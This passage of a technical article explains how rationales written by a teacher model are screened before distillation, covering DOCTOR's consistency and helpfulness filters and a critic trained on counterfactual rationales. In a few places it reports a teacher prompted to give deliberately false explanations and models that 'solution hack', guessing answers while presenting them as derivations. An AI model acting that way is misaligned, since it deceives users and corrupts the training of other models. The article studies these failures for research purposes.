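# Screening explanations from an unreliable teacher model: consistency and helpfulness filters, and critics trained on counterfactual examples

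## Why do explanations written by a large model need screening?

Developers often train a small language model on explanations written by a larger one. The larger model answers a set of questions and writes out its reasoning for each, and the small model learns to produce similar text. This method is cheap and often effective. But some explanations misstate the question, and others are true but don't help answer it. The small model learns from these as well as from the good ones. Screening identifies and removes the bad explanations before training.

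### Rationales, teachers and students

A rationale is an explanation, from one sentence to a page long, that should lead from an input (a question, a document, a conversation) to an output (an answer, a label, a reply). A rationale that a model writes step by step before answering is called a chain of thought. The model that writes the rationales is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. Training a student to imitate a teacher is called distillation, and in rationale distillation the student imitates the teacher's explanations. An unreliable teacher writes enough good rationales to be useful, but also enough bad ones that they need checking.

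Training and screening both rely on the probabilities that language models assign to text. Given the words so far, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given everything before it. If a model assigns 0.9 to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and then 0.5 to a full stop, the two tokens together have a probability of 0.45. Long passages have very small probabilities, so researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying. They usually compare probabilities rather than use one alone. For example, the same reply might have a probability of 0.02 after a conversation alone, and 0.10 after the conversation plus a good explanation of it.

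Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) described an early method for rationale distillation in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. They gave questions with known answers to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), added the words "Let's think step by step", and collected the model's reasoning and answers. They kept only the cases with correct answers and used them to train smaller student models of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters.

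Explanations written by a large model are attractive partly because they are cheap. Ho and colleagues spent $1,981 on OpenAI's models for their whole project, including preliminary experiments. On a low estimate, they put the cost of paying a person to supply one question with its bare answer at $0.67, and hand-written reasoning costs more. A teacher model can also write many different rationales for one question. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest student model got 33% right after training on one rationale per question and 53% after training on 64. Rationales also carry more information than bare answers, and the same student got 15% right when trained on answers alone. But on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the student got 76% right after training on bare answers and only 57% after training on rationales.

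The recipe has hardly changed since. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the same procedure: generate rationales, keep those whose answer matches the known one, and train the student on the survivors. In symbols, for an input x and a teacher's rationale r and answer y, training minimises

L = − Σ log P_S(r, y | x)

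where P_S is the student's probability and the sum runs over the examples that survived the answer check. Making L small means making the teacher's text probable. The formula has no term for whether r is true, so a false step that slips through pulls on the student just as a sound one does.

A developer could in principle train the student to match the teacher's full probabilities at each token, but proprietary models often do not expose them, and models from different families split text into different tokens. Training on the teacher's written text is a workable substitute because, according to *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), that text approximately reflects the teacher's distribution over whole passages. That distribution includes the teacher's habitual mistakes.

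Distillation also does not always improve the student. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared students before and after distillation, which earlier studies had not done. On five mathematics benchmarks, distillation made the student worse in most of the configurations they tried. It mostly helped on 15 other tasks, which they chose because the teachers did far better than the students. They do not settle on a cause, but one of several they suggest is that the rationales were poorer than the student's earlier training data.

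### Two ways for a rationale to fail

Suppose that Maya tells her friend Tom that her flight to Lisbon leaves at six tomorrow morning, and that the first train to the airport runs at seven. Tom replies that he will drive her. A student has to learn to produce Tom's reply, and a teacher might supply any of these as the thought behind it:

| Rationale | Consistent with the conversation? | Helpful for predicting Tom's reply? |
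|---|---|---|
| No train will get Maya to the airport in time, so she needs another way there. | Yes | Yes |
| Maya is flying to Lisbon tomorrow. | Yes | Hardly |
| Maya has just asked Tom for a lift. | No | Yes |
| Maya has decided to cancel her trip. | No | No |

A rationale is consistent if it agrees with the input it is about, and helpful to the extent that it makes the correct output, here Tom's reply, easier to predict. Only the helpfulness check requires knowing that reply.

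The invented request for a lift makes Tom's offer very probable, perhaps more so than the sound rationale about the trains does, so a filter that measured only helpfulness would pass it. A student trained on many rationales like it might well learn to invent requests. A filter for consistency alone would pass the remark about Lisbon, which only repeats what Maya has already told Tom. DOCTOR, a 2023 system for conversation, therefore runs a separate filter for each property. The standard recipe screens rationales only by checking the final answer, which is of little use here because a dozen different replies to Maya would be acceptable. Consistency and helpfulness are also distinct from faithfulness, which is whether a rationale reflects what actually determined the model's output.

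### How often rationales go wrong

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four models of the GPT-3 generation on questions about short passages and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 250 test examples in each of three datasets. The models gave their explanations either before the answer or after it. Ye and Durrett asked whether each explanation agreed with the passage, which they call factuality and which is consistency in the sense above. They also asked whether the explanation supported the model's own answer. (Confusingly, that is what they call consistency.)

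One of the datasets consisted of artificial passages, built so that the correct explanation was always two sentences from the passage and a program could check it. On these, the explanations of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, agreed with the passage 73% of the time when they came before the answer and 52% when they came after. The explanations that came after supported the answer 95% of the time, so more than four in ten of them supported the answer but misstated the passage. On harder questions, where Ye and Durrett checked the explanations by hand, the agreement rates were 80% for explanations before the answer and 69% for those after. In one of those passages, one manga series had 24 volumes and another had 64, but InstructGPT wrote in its explanation that the 24-volume series had 64. The strongest model in the study, text-davinci-002, did better on the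 artificial passages, with agreement rates of 92% before the answer and 83% after.

Bad explanations are worth catching because they tended to accompany bad answers. When InstructGPT answered first on the artificial passages, the explanation and the answer were either both right or both wrong in 90% of cases, compared with 67% when the explanation came first. Ye and Durrett used this link to choose among the model's five likeliest answers, taking the first whose explanation matched the passage, and accuracy rose from 52% to 75%. For natural text they had no exact check, so they counted the words that an explanation shared with its source. This gave some improvement, but they concede that the signal is weak. One reason may be that changing a single number, as in the manga case, leaves nearly every word the same.

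Explanations can also mislead the models that receive them, even when nobody intends it. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) put a larger "teacher" model's explanations in a smaller "student" model's prompt and measured the student's accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each take several facts to settle, the student scored 58% with its own explanations and 63% when the teacher explained every question. They then had the teacher explain only some of the questions. For each question, the teacher estimated how much its explanation would raise the student's probability for the correct answer, compared with the student's own explanation, and it explained the questions with the largest estimated gains first. Accuracy peaked at 71% with only 40% of the questions explained. Explaining the last fifth, which had the smallest estimated gains,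 lowered accuracy from 69% to 63%.

When Saha and colleagues reversed the order, so that the least promising explanations came first, the student's accuracy had fallen to chance by the time the teacher had explained 60% of the questions. Prompting the teacher to give deliberately false explanations lowered the student's accuracy by only about two points compared with honest ones. In these tests, which explanations the student received mattered much more than whether the teacher was prompted to deceive. However, the explanations appeared only in the student's prompt, and its parameters never changed. The experiment therefore shows that a bad explanation can lead the student to answer the current question wrongly, but not how much lasting harm the same text would do in training.

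All those models are long out of date, and current ones get far more answers right. For distillation, the pressing question is now how many of those right answers rest on bad reasoning, because an answer check lets such rationales through. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,528 solutions by 11 models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It looked for "solution hacking", which means reaching the right answer by guessing, searching or testing a remembered candidate when the problem called for a derivation. The share of correct answers that were hacks was highest for GPT-4.1, the oldest and weakest model in the group, at 44.1%. It was about 21% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 8.2%. Hacking was much more common on harder problems, rising from 2.2% of all solutions to easy, textbook-level problems to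 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

A solution can be a hack even if every sentence in it is true. One model, asked to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, estimated their size and tried nearby numbers until a set fit. A student model trained on that solution would learn to search for answers in the same way.

These figures come from a panel of three language models that voted on whether each solution was a hack. On 300 solutions labelled by PhD-level experts, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. That reasoning holds when hacks are about as common as they were in the labelled set, roughly a third. When hacks are rarer, there are fewer to miss and more clean solutions to flag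 by mistake, so the figures for the best models could be too high or too low.

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) examines a simpler problem, arithmetic errors. Its program recomputes the calculations that a model shows while solving engineering problems. Among correct answers, the share with at least one flagged miscalculation ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2% for Qwen3-235B. Part of that spread probably comes from how much working each model shows, as the program could read about three times as many calculations in a typical Qwen response. Experts upheld 171 of the 189 flags they ruled on, but the arithmetic check and a model judge together caught only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers.

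Estimates for small models are higher. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning in 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one illustration from the paper, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes down 12, which is correct only because the two errors cancel. But language models did the scoring, and a solution counted as flawed if its average step score was below 0.8, so one half-credit step in a two-step solution was enough. These figures deserve less weight than those backed by expert checks, and few people would choose models of this size as teachers.

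Models that judge other models' work can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which matters because a screening system may itself use a model as its judge. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) studied reward models, whose verdicts steer the training of other models, and language models used as judges. It used 1,000 comparisons between two responses, each with three to seven specific reasons from human annotators, and asked 19 models for a verdict and a short list of reasons. Even the strongest models recovered less than 40% of the human reasons. One task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the response that people had preferred. o3 pointed out that the other response broke the limit and never named the product, and it matched three of the four human reasons. o3-mini matched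 none of them and instead praised the emojis and clear labels.

The 40% measures overlap with a human checklist, and a model may well give a sound reason that no annotator wrote down, so the other 60% are not necessarily errors. The training results are stronger evidence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, its overlap with the human reasons fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

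Removing flawed rationales may hurt a student model if it leaves too few training examples. In an early test, Ho and colleagues read the 170 rationales that had passed their answer check on Date Understanding, a set of multiple-choice questions about calendar dates. They found reasoning errors in 27.6% and removed those by hand, leaving 123. Accuracy fell from 60% to 55% for the largest student and from 39% to 29% for the 1.3-billion-parameter student. But the hand-picked rationales still gave better results than 123 chosen at random from the unscreened set, which gave 50% and 19%. The test is tiny and uses a single dataset (the percentages imply 111 questions, so five points is about six answers). Still, it suggests that a filter must improve the rationales enough to make up for the examples it removes, or the teacher must write replacements, which is practical when it can write 64 rationales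 for one question.

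## How does a two-filter system work from start to finish?

*Dialogue Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Commonsense-aware Conversational Agents* (Chae, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduces DOCTOR, a small language model that writes rationales for conversations. A chatbot receives each rationale along with the conversation and produces the next turn. To get training data, the researchers had ChatGPT write nearly half a million candidate rationales and ran two filters over them, one for consistency and one for helpfulness.

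### Clues spread over several turns

The clues needed for a good reply are often spread over several turns of a conversation. In one of the paper's conversations, a woman has lost her handbag, which held her chequebook and work papers. Over several turns, she says that she spent the morning with a friend and went shopping after lunch, that the bag was not in her car, and that she tried her friend's office before going to the police. A chatbot working from one-line inferences, such as that someone "needs to call the police", tells her to call the police, although she has already been to see them. Combining the clues leads to the better suggestion that she look in the place where she had lunch.

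Chae and colleagues wanted rationales that gather such clues. When they only asked ChatGPT to reason step by step, it relied on what the speakers had said outright and often wrote inconsistent or unhelpful rationales. So they also gave it the real reply and a fixed format.

### Writing the candidates

For every turn after the opening one, ChatGPT received the conversation so far, U, and the turn that actually came next, u. The aim was to find the rationale Z that is most probable given both:

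Z* = argmax_Z P_T(Z | u, U)

where P_T is the teacher's probability and "argmax" picks out the Z for which it is highest. In practice nobody searched for a single best rationale. ChatGPT wrote ten candidates for each turn, with enough randomness to make them differ.

Showing the teacher the correct output is called answer-conditioned generation. It is useful here because a teacher that had to guess the reply might write a sound rationale for one that nobody gave. The danger is leakage, where the rationale reveals the reply instead of giving reasons for it. Chae and colleagues therefore told ChatGPT to leave the reply out of the rationale and to "pretend you don't know" it. But they also told it that the last step should be about guessing the reply and be "closely related" to it, which is hard to reconcile with the other instructions.

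One of the five worked examples in the prompt shows the difficulty. Two people covered in mosquito bites decide to douse themselves in beer so that the insects will get drunk and fall asleep. The real reply is a shout to run, because the mosquitoes are thirsty for more. The human-written rationale ends by suggesting that the beer might attract the mosquitoes and make them swarm. Nothing in the conversation suggests this, so the writer could only have got it from the reply. The prompt included this example for every rationale ChatGPT wrote.

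*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) describes a similar instruction for an easier task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the correct yes-or-no label for a question and has to justify it without writing "yes", "no", "true", "false" or a synonym. A developer can enforce most of that rule with a short list of banned words. Such a list wouldn't work for a conversational reply, because ChatGPT can paraphrase the reply in too many ways.

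### Three questions and eleven types

Each candidate rationale consists of three questions, each followed by its answer. To steer ChatGPT towards what the speakers had left unsaid, Chae and colleagues required every question to use one of 11 relation types from ATOMIC, a large collection of everyday knowledge about people and events. Eight of the types concern people. In their names, "x" stands for the person who acts and "o" for anyone else involved. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020) illustrates them with the example of one person giving another a gift:

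| Type | What it covers | For the gift |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | What the giver meant to do | Be thoughtful |
| xNeed | What the giver had to do first | Buy the present |
| xReact | How the giver feels | Good about themselves |
| xWant | What the giver wants next | To hug the recipient |
| xAttr | How others see the giver | Generous |
| oReact | How the recipient feels | Appreciated |
| oWant | What the recipient wants next | To open the gift |
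| oEffect | What the recipient does as a result | Blushes |

The remaining three types (isBefore, isAfter and Causes) cover what happened earlier, what happens later and what brought an event about.

One conversation from the finished dataset shows what ChatGPT did with this format. Viggo left his coffee mug on a counter, and his friend Yovani picked it up for him. Viggo thanks Yovani and calls him a lifesaver. In the real reply, Yovani says "Any time" and adds that he knows how much Viggo loves his coffee in the morning.

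ChatGPT's rationale begins with what Yovani did for Viggo (he picked up the forgotten mug) and how Viggo reacted (he was grateful). The last question is what Yovani might want to convey, and ChatGPT answered that, based on their previous interactions, it might be that he understands how important coffee is to Viggo and is always willing to help.

The first two answers come directly from the conversation. The last is partly invented, since the conversation mentions a mug but nobody says that Viggo cares about coffee. The most likely source is the reply, as with the mosquitoes. ChatGPT also used the types loosely, labelling the question about what Yovani did as oReact, the type for other people's feelings.

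Across the dataset, the question types changed from step to step in a sensible way. In the first step, 40% of the questions were about what a person is like or what role they have (xAttr). In the second, 55% were about the other person's reaction (oReact). In the last, the most common types were xWant and oWant, which together made up 43% of the questions and fit the task of guessing what someone will say next.

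Chae and colleagues settled on three steps after a small test. ChatGPT wrote rationales of one to five steps for each of 100 conversations, and three paid workers rated them:

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 79.9 | 80.7 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Consistency | 78.1 | 87.5 | 91.2 | 88.5 | 86.9 |
| Helpfulness | 77.9 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
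| Specificity | 83.4 | 81.1 | 86.9 | 88.0 | 83.2 |

The evidence is clearest that one step is too few for consistency. The case for three steps over four is weaker, because four steps scored slightly higher for specificity and the helpfulness scores all lie within five points of each other, a small difference for a sample of 100 conversations. The workers also agreed least about helpfulness, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.82 for consistency. A fixed number of steps also will not suit every turn. ChatGPT could write "None" when a reply needed no explanation, but Chae and colleagues later found that DOCTOR wrote elaborate rationales for simple exchanges such as greetings.

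### What the two filters removed

The conversations came from four existing collections. DailyDialog, DREAM and MuTual are human-made. The fourth, SODA, is the work of Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *SODA*, who had GPT-3.5 write 1.5 million conversations, each starting from a piece of commonsense knowledge. In that part of the data, the "real" reply is therefore machine-written too. (Chae and colleagues say that they included 5% of SODA, but that would be about 75,000 conversations and they used only 10,000 in total, so the exact mix is unclear.)

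Every candidate rationale went through both filters. The consistency filter was a critic that estimated the probability that a rationale agreed with the conversation and discarded the rationale if that probability was too low. Chae and colleagues trained it to tell good rationales from counterfactual ones, which ChatGPT wrote after seeing only the last turn of the conversation and the reply.

The helpfulness filter uses Cosmo, a dialogue model that Kim and colleagues trained on SODA, to calculate how probable the real reply is given the conversation, with and without the rationale. It discards the rationale if adding it makes the reply noticeably less probable.

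Together the filters removed 122,319 candidates, which was 24.98% of the total. The total was therefore 122,319 / 0.2498, or about 490,000, and about 367,000 survived. The consistency filter rejected 15.78% of all candidates and the helpfulness filter rejected 11.10%. Both rejected the same 1.90%, which has to come off the sum once to avoid counting it twice:

15.78% + 11.10% − 1.90% = 24.98%

The same figures fill in a complete table, with approximate numbers of candidates in brackets:

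| | Helpfulness filter kept | Helpfulness filter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency filter kept** | 75.02% (367,000) | 9.20% (45,000) |
| **Consistency filter rejected** | 13.88% (68,000) | 1.90% (9,300) |

It would be natural to expect a large overlap, on the theory that a careless rationale is careless in every way. To see how large the overlap actually is, suppose that the filters had nothing to do with each other. The helpfulness filter would then reject 11.10% of any group of candidates, including the 15.78% that the consistency filter rejected, and the overlap would be

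0.1578 × 0.1110 = 0.0175, or 1.75%

The real overlap of 1.90% is barely higher, a difference of about 700 candidates out of 490,000. The helpfulness filter rejected 12.0% of the rationales that had failed the consistency check and 10.9% of those that had passed it, so one filter's verdict is almost no help in predicting the other's.

In one conversation, a child thanks their mother for some library books, and the mother replies that she is happy to help find enjoyable ones. The helpfulness filter rejected the rationale that she might want to foster a love of reading. This rationale fits the conversation well enough, but it is too general to point to her reply.

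In another conversation, someone learns that a student bus pass is free apart from a monthly sticker, and asks what the sticker costs. According to one rationale, this person wants to know the sticker's cost, which nearly reveals the reply, and might want to compare the sticker with a regular monthly pass. The critic assigned a probability of only 0.10 that this rationale agreed with the conversation, and the consistency filter rejected it. The guess about motive may be why, since nobody in the conversation mentions that comparison.

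Neither filter can replace the other. The consistency filter alone would have kept 45,000 rationales that the helpfulness filter rejects, and the helpfulness filter alone would have kept 68,000 that fail the consistency check. Chae and colleagues take the small overlap as proof that both filters are necessary.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. A filter that threw out 11.10% of the candidates at random would also overlap with the consistency filter on about 1.75%. The small overlap shows that the filters remove different rationales, but not that either removes the right ones. To check that, people have to read what each filter kept and rejected. Chae and colleagues ran such a comparison, and the judges tended to prefer the rationales that had passed.

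### The finished dataset and its cost

The surviving rationales make up a dataset called DONUT, which covers 10,000 conversations and 46,000 turns, with an average of about eight rationales per turn. Ho and colleagues found that training on many rationales per question helps, so keeping several per turn makes sense if that benefit carries over to conversation.

DONUT was large for its time. CICERO, the largest of the three human-annotated datasets the paper compares it with, has 53,000 inferences averaging 12 words each, while DONUT's rationales average 79 words. Datasets of this size soon became less unusual. *ConvoSense* (2024), for example, presents more than 500,000 GPT-written inferences for 12,000 conversations.

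Using ChatGPT cost about $1,200, or 0.3 cents per rationale. That excludes the labour of Chae and colleagues, who picked out a consistent rationale by hand for each of 6,000 other conversations to train the critic. At a minute each, that would take 100 hours.

Chae and colleagues also asked judges to compare DONUT with CICERO and with Reflect-9K, a smaller human-written dataset. The judges preferred DONUT on all five criteria, including how helpful the annotation was for predicting the reply. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the judges saw only the last answer from each DONUT rationale, a choice made to match the formats. ChatGPT wrote that answer with the reply in view and under instructions to stay close to it. The judges were also comparing annotations of two different conversations.

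### From rationales to replies

Chae and colleagues built the student, DOCTOR, from OPT-1.3B, an openly available language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it on 80% of the annotated data to produce a rationale from the conversation alone. In the notation above, training raises P_S(Z | U), the student's probability for the rationale given the conversation. The student doesn't get the reply u because in real use nobody has said it yet. It therefore has to imitate rationales that were written with access to the reply. When an answer depends on the reply, as with Viggo's love of coffee, the student can only learn to guess.

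DOCTOR writes out the questions as well as the answers, one pair after another, so that each answer can build on the earlier ones. The questions seem to be worth the extra text. When Chae and colleagues removed them from the training data, ChatGPT's replies matched the real ones slightly less closely, and their score on a standard measure of shared words fell from 19.6 to 18.5.

A separate dialogue model then uses the rationale to write a reply, without any further training. For Cosmo, Chae and colleagues put the rationale before the conversation, with a separator in between. It replaced the short description of the situation that appears in that position in Cosmo's training data, SODA. For ChatGPT, they put the rationale in the prompt and said the model could ignore it if it was misleading. This gives some protection against bad rationales that the filters and the student's training have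 failed to prevent.

In one of the paper's examples, a caller asks for Anna, who is out, and leaves a message: Anna is coming to tea and should bring the caller's French dictionary if she has it. In the real dialogue, the person who answered the phone then asks where the caller is calling from. Without a rationale, ChatGPT's reply is just a promise to pass on the message. DOCTOR's rationale ends with the suggestion that the person taking the message might need the caller's address "in order to deliver the message to Anna". With this rationale, ChatGPT's reply also includes a request for the address, which brings it closer to the real one. The question is sensible, but the rationale's reason for it makes little sense, because nobody needs the caller's address to give Anna a message.

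Chae and colleagues tested DOCTOR only on casual conversations between two people, and they leave group and task-focused conversations to later work. They also urge caution in training on DONUT because all its rationales are machine-written. DOCTOR performed better in their own tests, but Finch and Choi (2024), in *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models*, found that 81% of the time judges preferred replies from GPT-3.5 with a better prompt and no rationale.

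The models date from 2023 or earlier. The paper identifies its teacher only as ChatGPT, which was probably a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the versions available when the paper came out were shut down in September 2024, so the work can probably no longer be repeated with the original teacher. The rejection rates of 15.78% and 11.10% depend on that teacher as much as on the filters, and a stronger teacher would presumably write fewer rationales that deserve rejection.

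Developers still use the general design with newer models. In *DAIS*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek models write rationales for Qwen students with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their questions have known answers, so an answer check could replace the helpfulness filter. They kept the first candidate rationale that reached the right answer and based every step on the input or on earlier steps. They then split each rationale into questions and answers, much as in DOCTOR. On questions about complying with the EU's AI Act, students trained this way averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 53% for students that learned from the same rationales as continuous text. When the later questions came without the answers to the earlier ones, accuracy fell to 49%, below the 52% the students scored before any training.

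## How do counterfactual examples teach a critic to spot inconsistency?

A critic that judges consistency has to learn from labeled examples of both good and bad rationales. Bad ones take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to check each rationale against its conversation, and if the teacher is good, most will have nothing wrong with them. Chae and colleagues avoided this work by generating bad rationales with ChatGPT, which they showed too little of the conversation to get the facts right. Their method is loosely related to an older technique called counterfactually augmented data.

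### Changing one thing and flipping the label

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) studies how to stop classifiers from relying on accidental patterns. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the data, the word "romantic" was associated with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones, so simple classifiers treated both words as evidence of the reviewer's opinion, even though a horror film can be excellent.

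Paid workers rewrote about 2,400 movie reviews. Each new version had to express the opposite opinion, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

Workers had no reason to edit the word "horror", which doesn't express an opinion. When they rewrote a negative review containing it as a positive one, the word stayed in both versions, so it no longer predicts the label. The word "worst" still predicts the label because it appears in only one version. A classifier trained on both versions has to rely on what the workers changed.

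The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers on original and rewritten reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier that weighs individual words, and BERT is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

| Training data | SVM, original | SVM, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
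| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on the rewritten ones, and doubling the number of originals barely helped. Adding the rewritten reviews instead lowered both classifiers' accuracy on the originals by less than two points. It also raised BERT's accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts.

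Another of their tasks is closer to a critic's job because it involves comparing two texts. A classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. On a standard dataset, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 69% right, about twice the rate for guessing, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had habits that hinted at the label. Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit only the premise in some pairs and only the hypothesis in others. Editing the premise meant that the same hypothesis appeared with different labels. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the edited pairs did no better than guessing.

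A critic could take the same shortcut by judging the rationale without using the conversation. To prevent this, the training data would need to pair the same rationale with two conversations, one it fits and one it doesn't.

Human editing is slow and expensive. Workers took about five minutes to edit each review, and *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of writing and checking one example at about $0.80. At that price, 6,000 bad examples would cost $4,800. At the 0.3 cents per rationale that Chae and colleagues paid, ChatGPT could write 6,000 rationales for about $18.

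### How DOCTOR's critic was trained

Chae and colleagues began with 6,000 SODA conversations that they were not using for DONUT. For each one, ChatGPT wrote rationales from the context U (the turns so far) and the real reply u, and the researchers chose one that fitted the conversation as the good example, Z*.

They then deleted every turn in the context except the last. ChatGPT wrote another rationale from this truncated context, Ũ, and the same reply:

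Z̃ = argmax_Z P_T(Z | u, Ũ)

Z̃ is the counterfactual rationale, which serves as the bad example. For training, they paired both rationales with the full conversation, so the critic received (U, Z*) labelled as consistent and (U, Z̃) labelled as inconsistent. (The main text of the paper pairs Z̃ with the truncated context, but the appendix describes the procedure given here. The difference matters because a critic trained on truncated contexts could get every label right just by checking whether the conversation had more than one turn.)

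This produced 12,000 examples: 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, with no conversation in more than one set. The critic itself is RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 that is better suited to classifying text than to writing it. If C(U, Z) is the critic's probability that rationale Z is consistent with conversation U, the usual training loss for such a classifier is, for each pair of rationales,

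−log C(U, Z*) − log(1 − C(U, Z̃))

The loss is small when the critic assigns a high probability to the good rationale and a low one to the bad. Training took 750 updates, or three passes through the data in batches of 40, and needed only one graphics card. The critic got 93% of the test examples right, but those examples came from the same procedure as the training examples, so this figure doesn't measure how well the critic catches errors that ChatGPT makes naturally.

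Suppose that in Maya and Tom's conversation, Maya's last turn had been to say that the first train to the airport runs at seven. ChatGPT would receive only that turn and Tom's offer to drive her. It might generate the explanation that she has to collect a visitor, which is plausible but doesn't fit the earlier turns about her flight to Lisbon. This is a useful example of a bad explanation because it is fluent and on topic, so a critic needs the earlier turns to detect the error.

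### What else the critic may have learned

ChatGPT might also guess correctly that Maya needs to be at the airport before seven, and the critic would then learn to reject a true statement. Such lucky guesses are more likely because the reply carries information about the deleted turns. Chae and colleagues reason that a rationale based on the last turn alone "ought to be inconsistent" with the conversation, but do not report checking whether it was.

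Suppose that one in five of the counterfactual rationales is actually consistent, and therefore mislabeled. The data would then contain 7,200 consistent rationales, 6,000 with the right label and 1,200 with the wrong one. If the critic could not tell the two groups apart, it would do best to assign every one of them a probability of 6,000/7,200, or 0.83. With a cut-off of about 0.5, it would still accept them all.

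The critic can probably tell the mislabelled rationales from the hand-picked ones by their scope. The mislabelled ones come from a teacher that saw only one turn, so they will tend to be narrow, while the hand-picked ones can draw on the whole conversation. The critic could therefore do well by measuring how much of the conversation a rationale covers, without checking whether the rationale is true. It might then reject rationales that are narrow but accurate.

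The bus-pass conversation fits this explanation. The critic assigned a probability of 0.99 to a rationale that starts with the passenger's opening question about the price of a pass, moves on to the student pass and ends with the cost of the sticker. The rationale it rejected starts much later in the conversation.

Another example suggests a different shortcut. A customer is returning a broken mobile phone, and the shop assistant's real reply asks exactly what is wrong with it. The critic assigned 0.99 to the rationale that the assistant needs to know the fault to process the return. It assigned 0.48 to another, which the filter rejected. The rejected rationale was that the customer is returning the phone because it is broken, the assistant wants to know what is wrong, and the customer might mention a cracked screen or faulty buttons. It doesn't contradict the conversation, and both rationales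 cover much the same turns.

However, the rejected rationale is written as if the assistant's question had already been asked, and it speculates about the answer. The rejected bus-pass rationale also discusses why the passenger asks a question that hasn't come up yet. When ChatGPT is given only the last turn and the reply, it has little to write about except the reply. The critic may therefore have learned that rationales which focus on the reply are bad. That could help it catch leakage, but it isn't a check for consistency. Two published examples are too few to show which shortcuts, if any, the critic uses.

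Selection may have added another difference between the good and bad rationales. The researchers chose each good rationale by hand but used the bad ones without selecting among them. If they tended to choose clear and specific rationales, the critic may have learned to recognise good writing. Choosing the bad rationales with equal care would have reduced this difference and removed those that happened to be true.

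Even careful edits leave traces that a model can detect. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from rewritten ones, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These traces did little harm in their data because the original and rewritten reviews both included positive and negative ones. In the critic's data, however, every rationale from a full conversation is labelled good and every rationale from a truncated one is labelled bad, so any trace of a rationale's origin also reveals its label.

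Three tests, none of which Chae and colleagues report, would help show what the critic learned. The first is to train a second critic on the rationales alone. If it also got about 93% right, the original critic might hardly be using the conversation. The second is to change one fact in a conversation, so that a good rationale becomes false, and see whether the critic's probability falls. The third is to give the critic a short, true rationale about a single turn, to see whether it penalises narrow rationales.

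*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar test for a language model used as a judge. For each pair, Mistral-7B wrote one response that met a given requirement and another that violated it, and the researchers checked the contrast by hand. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each response separately. It got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both responses the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each response would get both right 25% of the time, so the judge was not much better than chance.

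### Adding one fault at a time

Researchers can ask a model to rewrite a good text so that it fails in one particular way, instead of hiding information from the teacher. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a method called ALFA, which trains models to ask patients better follow-up questions. ALFA divides question quality into six attributes, including clarity, medical accuracy and focus. For example, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is more focused than "Has anyone in your family been sick?"

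They started with real questions from an online medical forum. For each question and attribute, Llama 3.1 405B wrote an improved version and a worsened version, and tried to keep everything else the same. With the original, this gives three versions and so three possible pairs. GPT-4o then judged which question in each pair was better on that attribute, and the researchers kept the pair only if the verdict matched the intended change. The table shows the percentage of pairs they kept:

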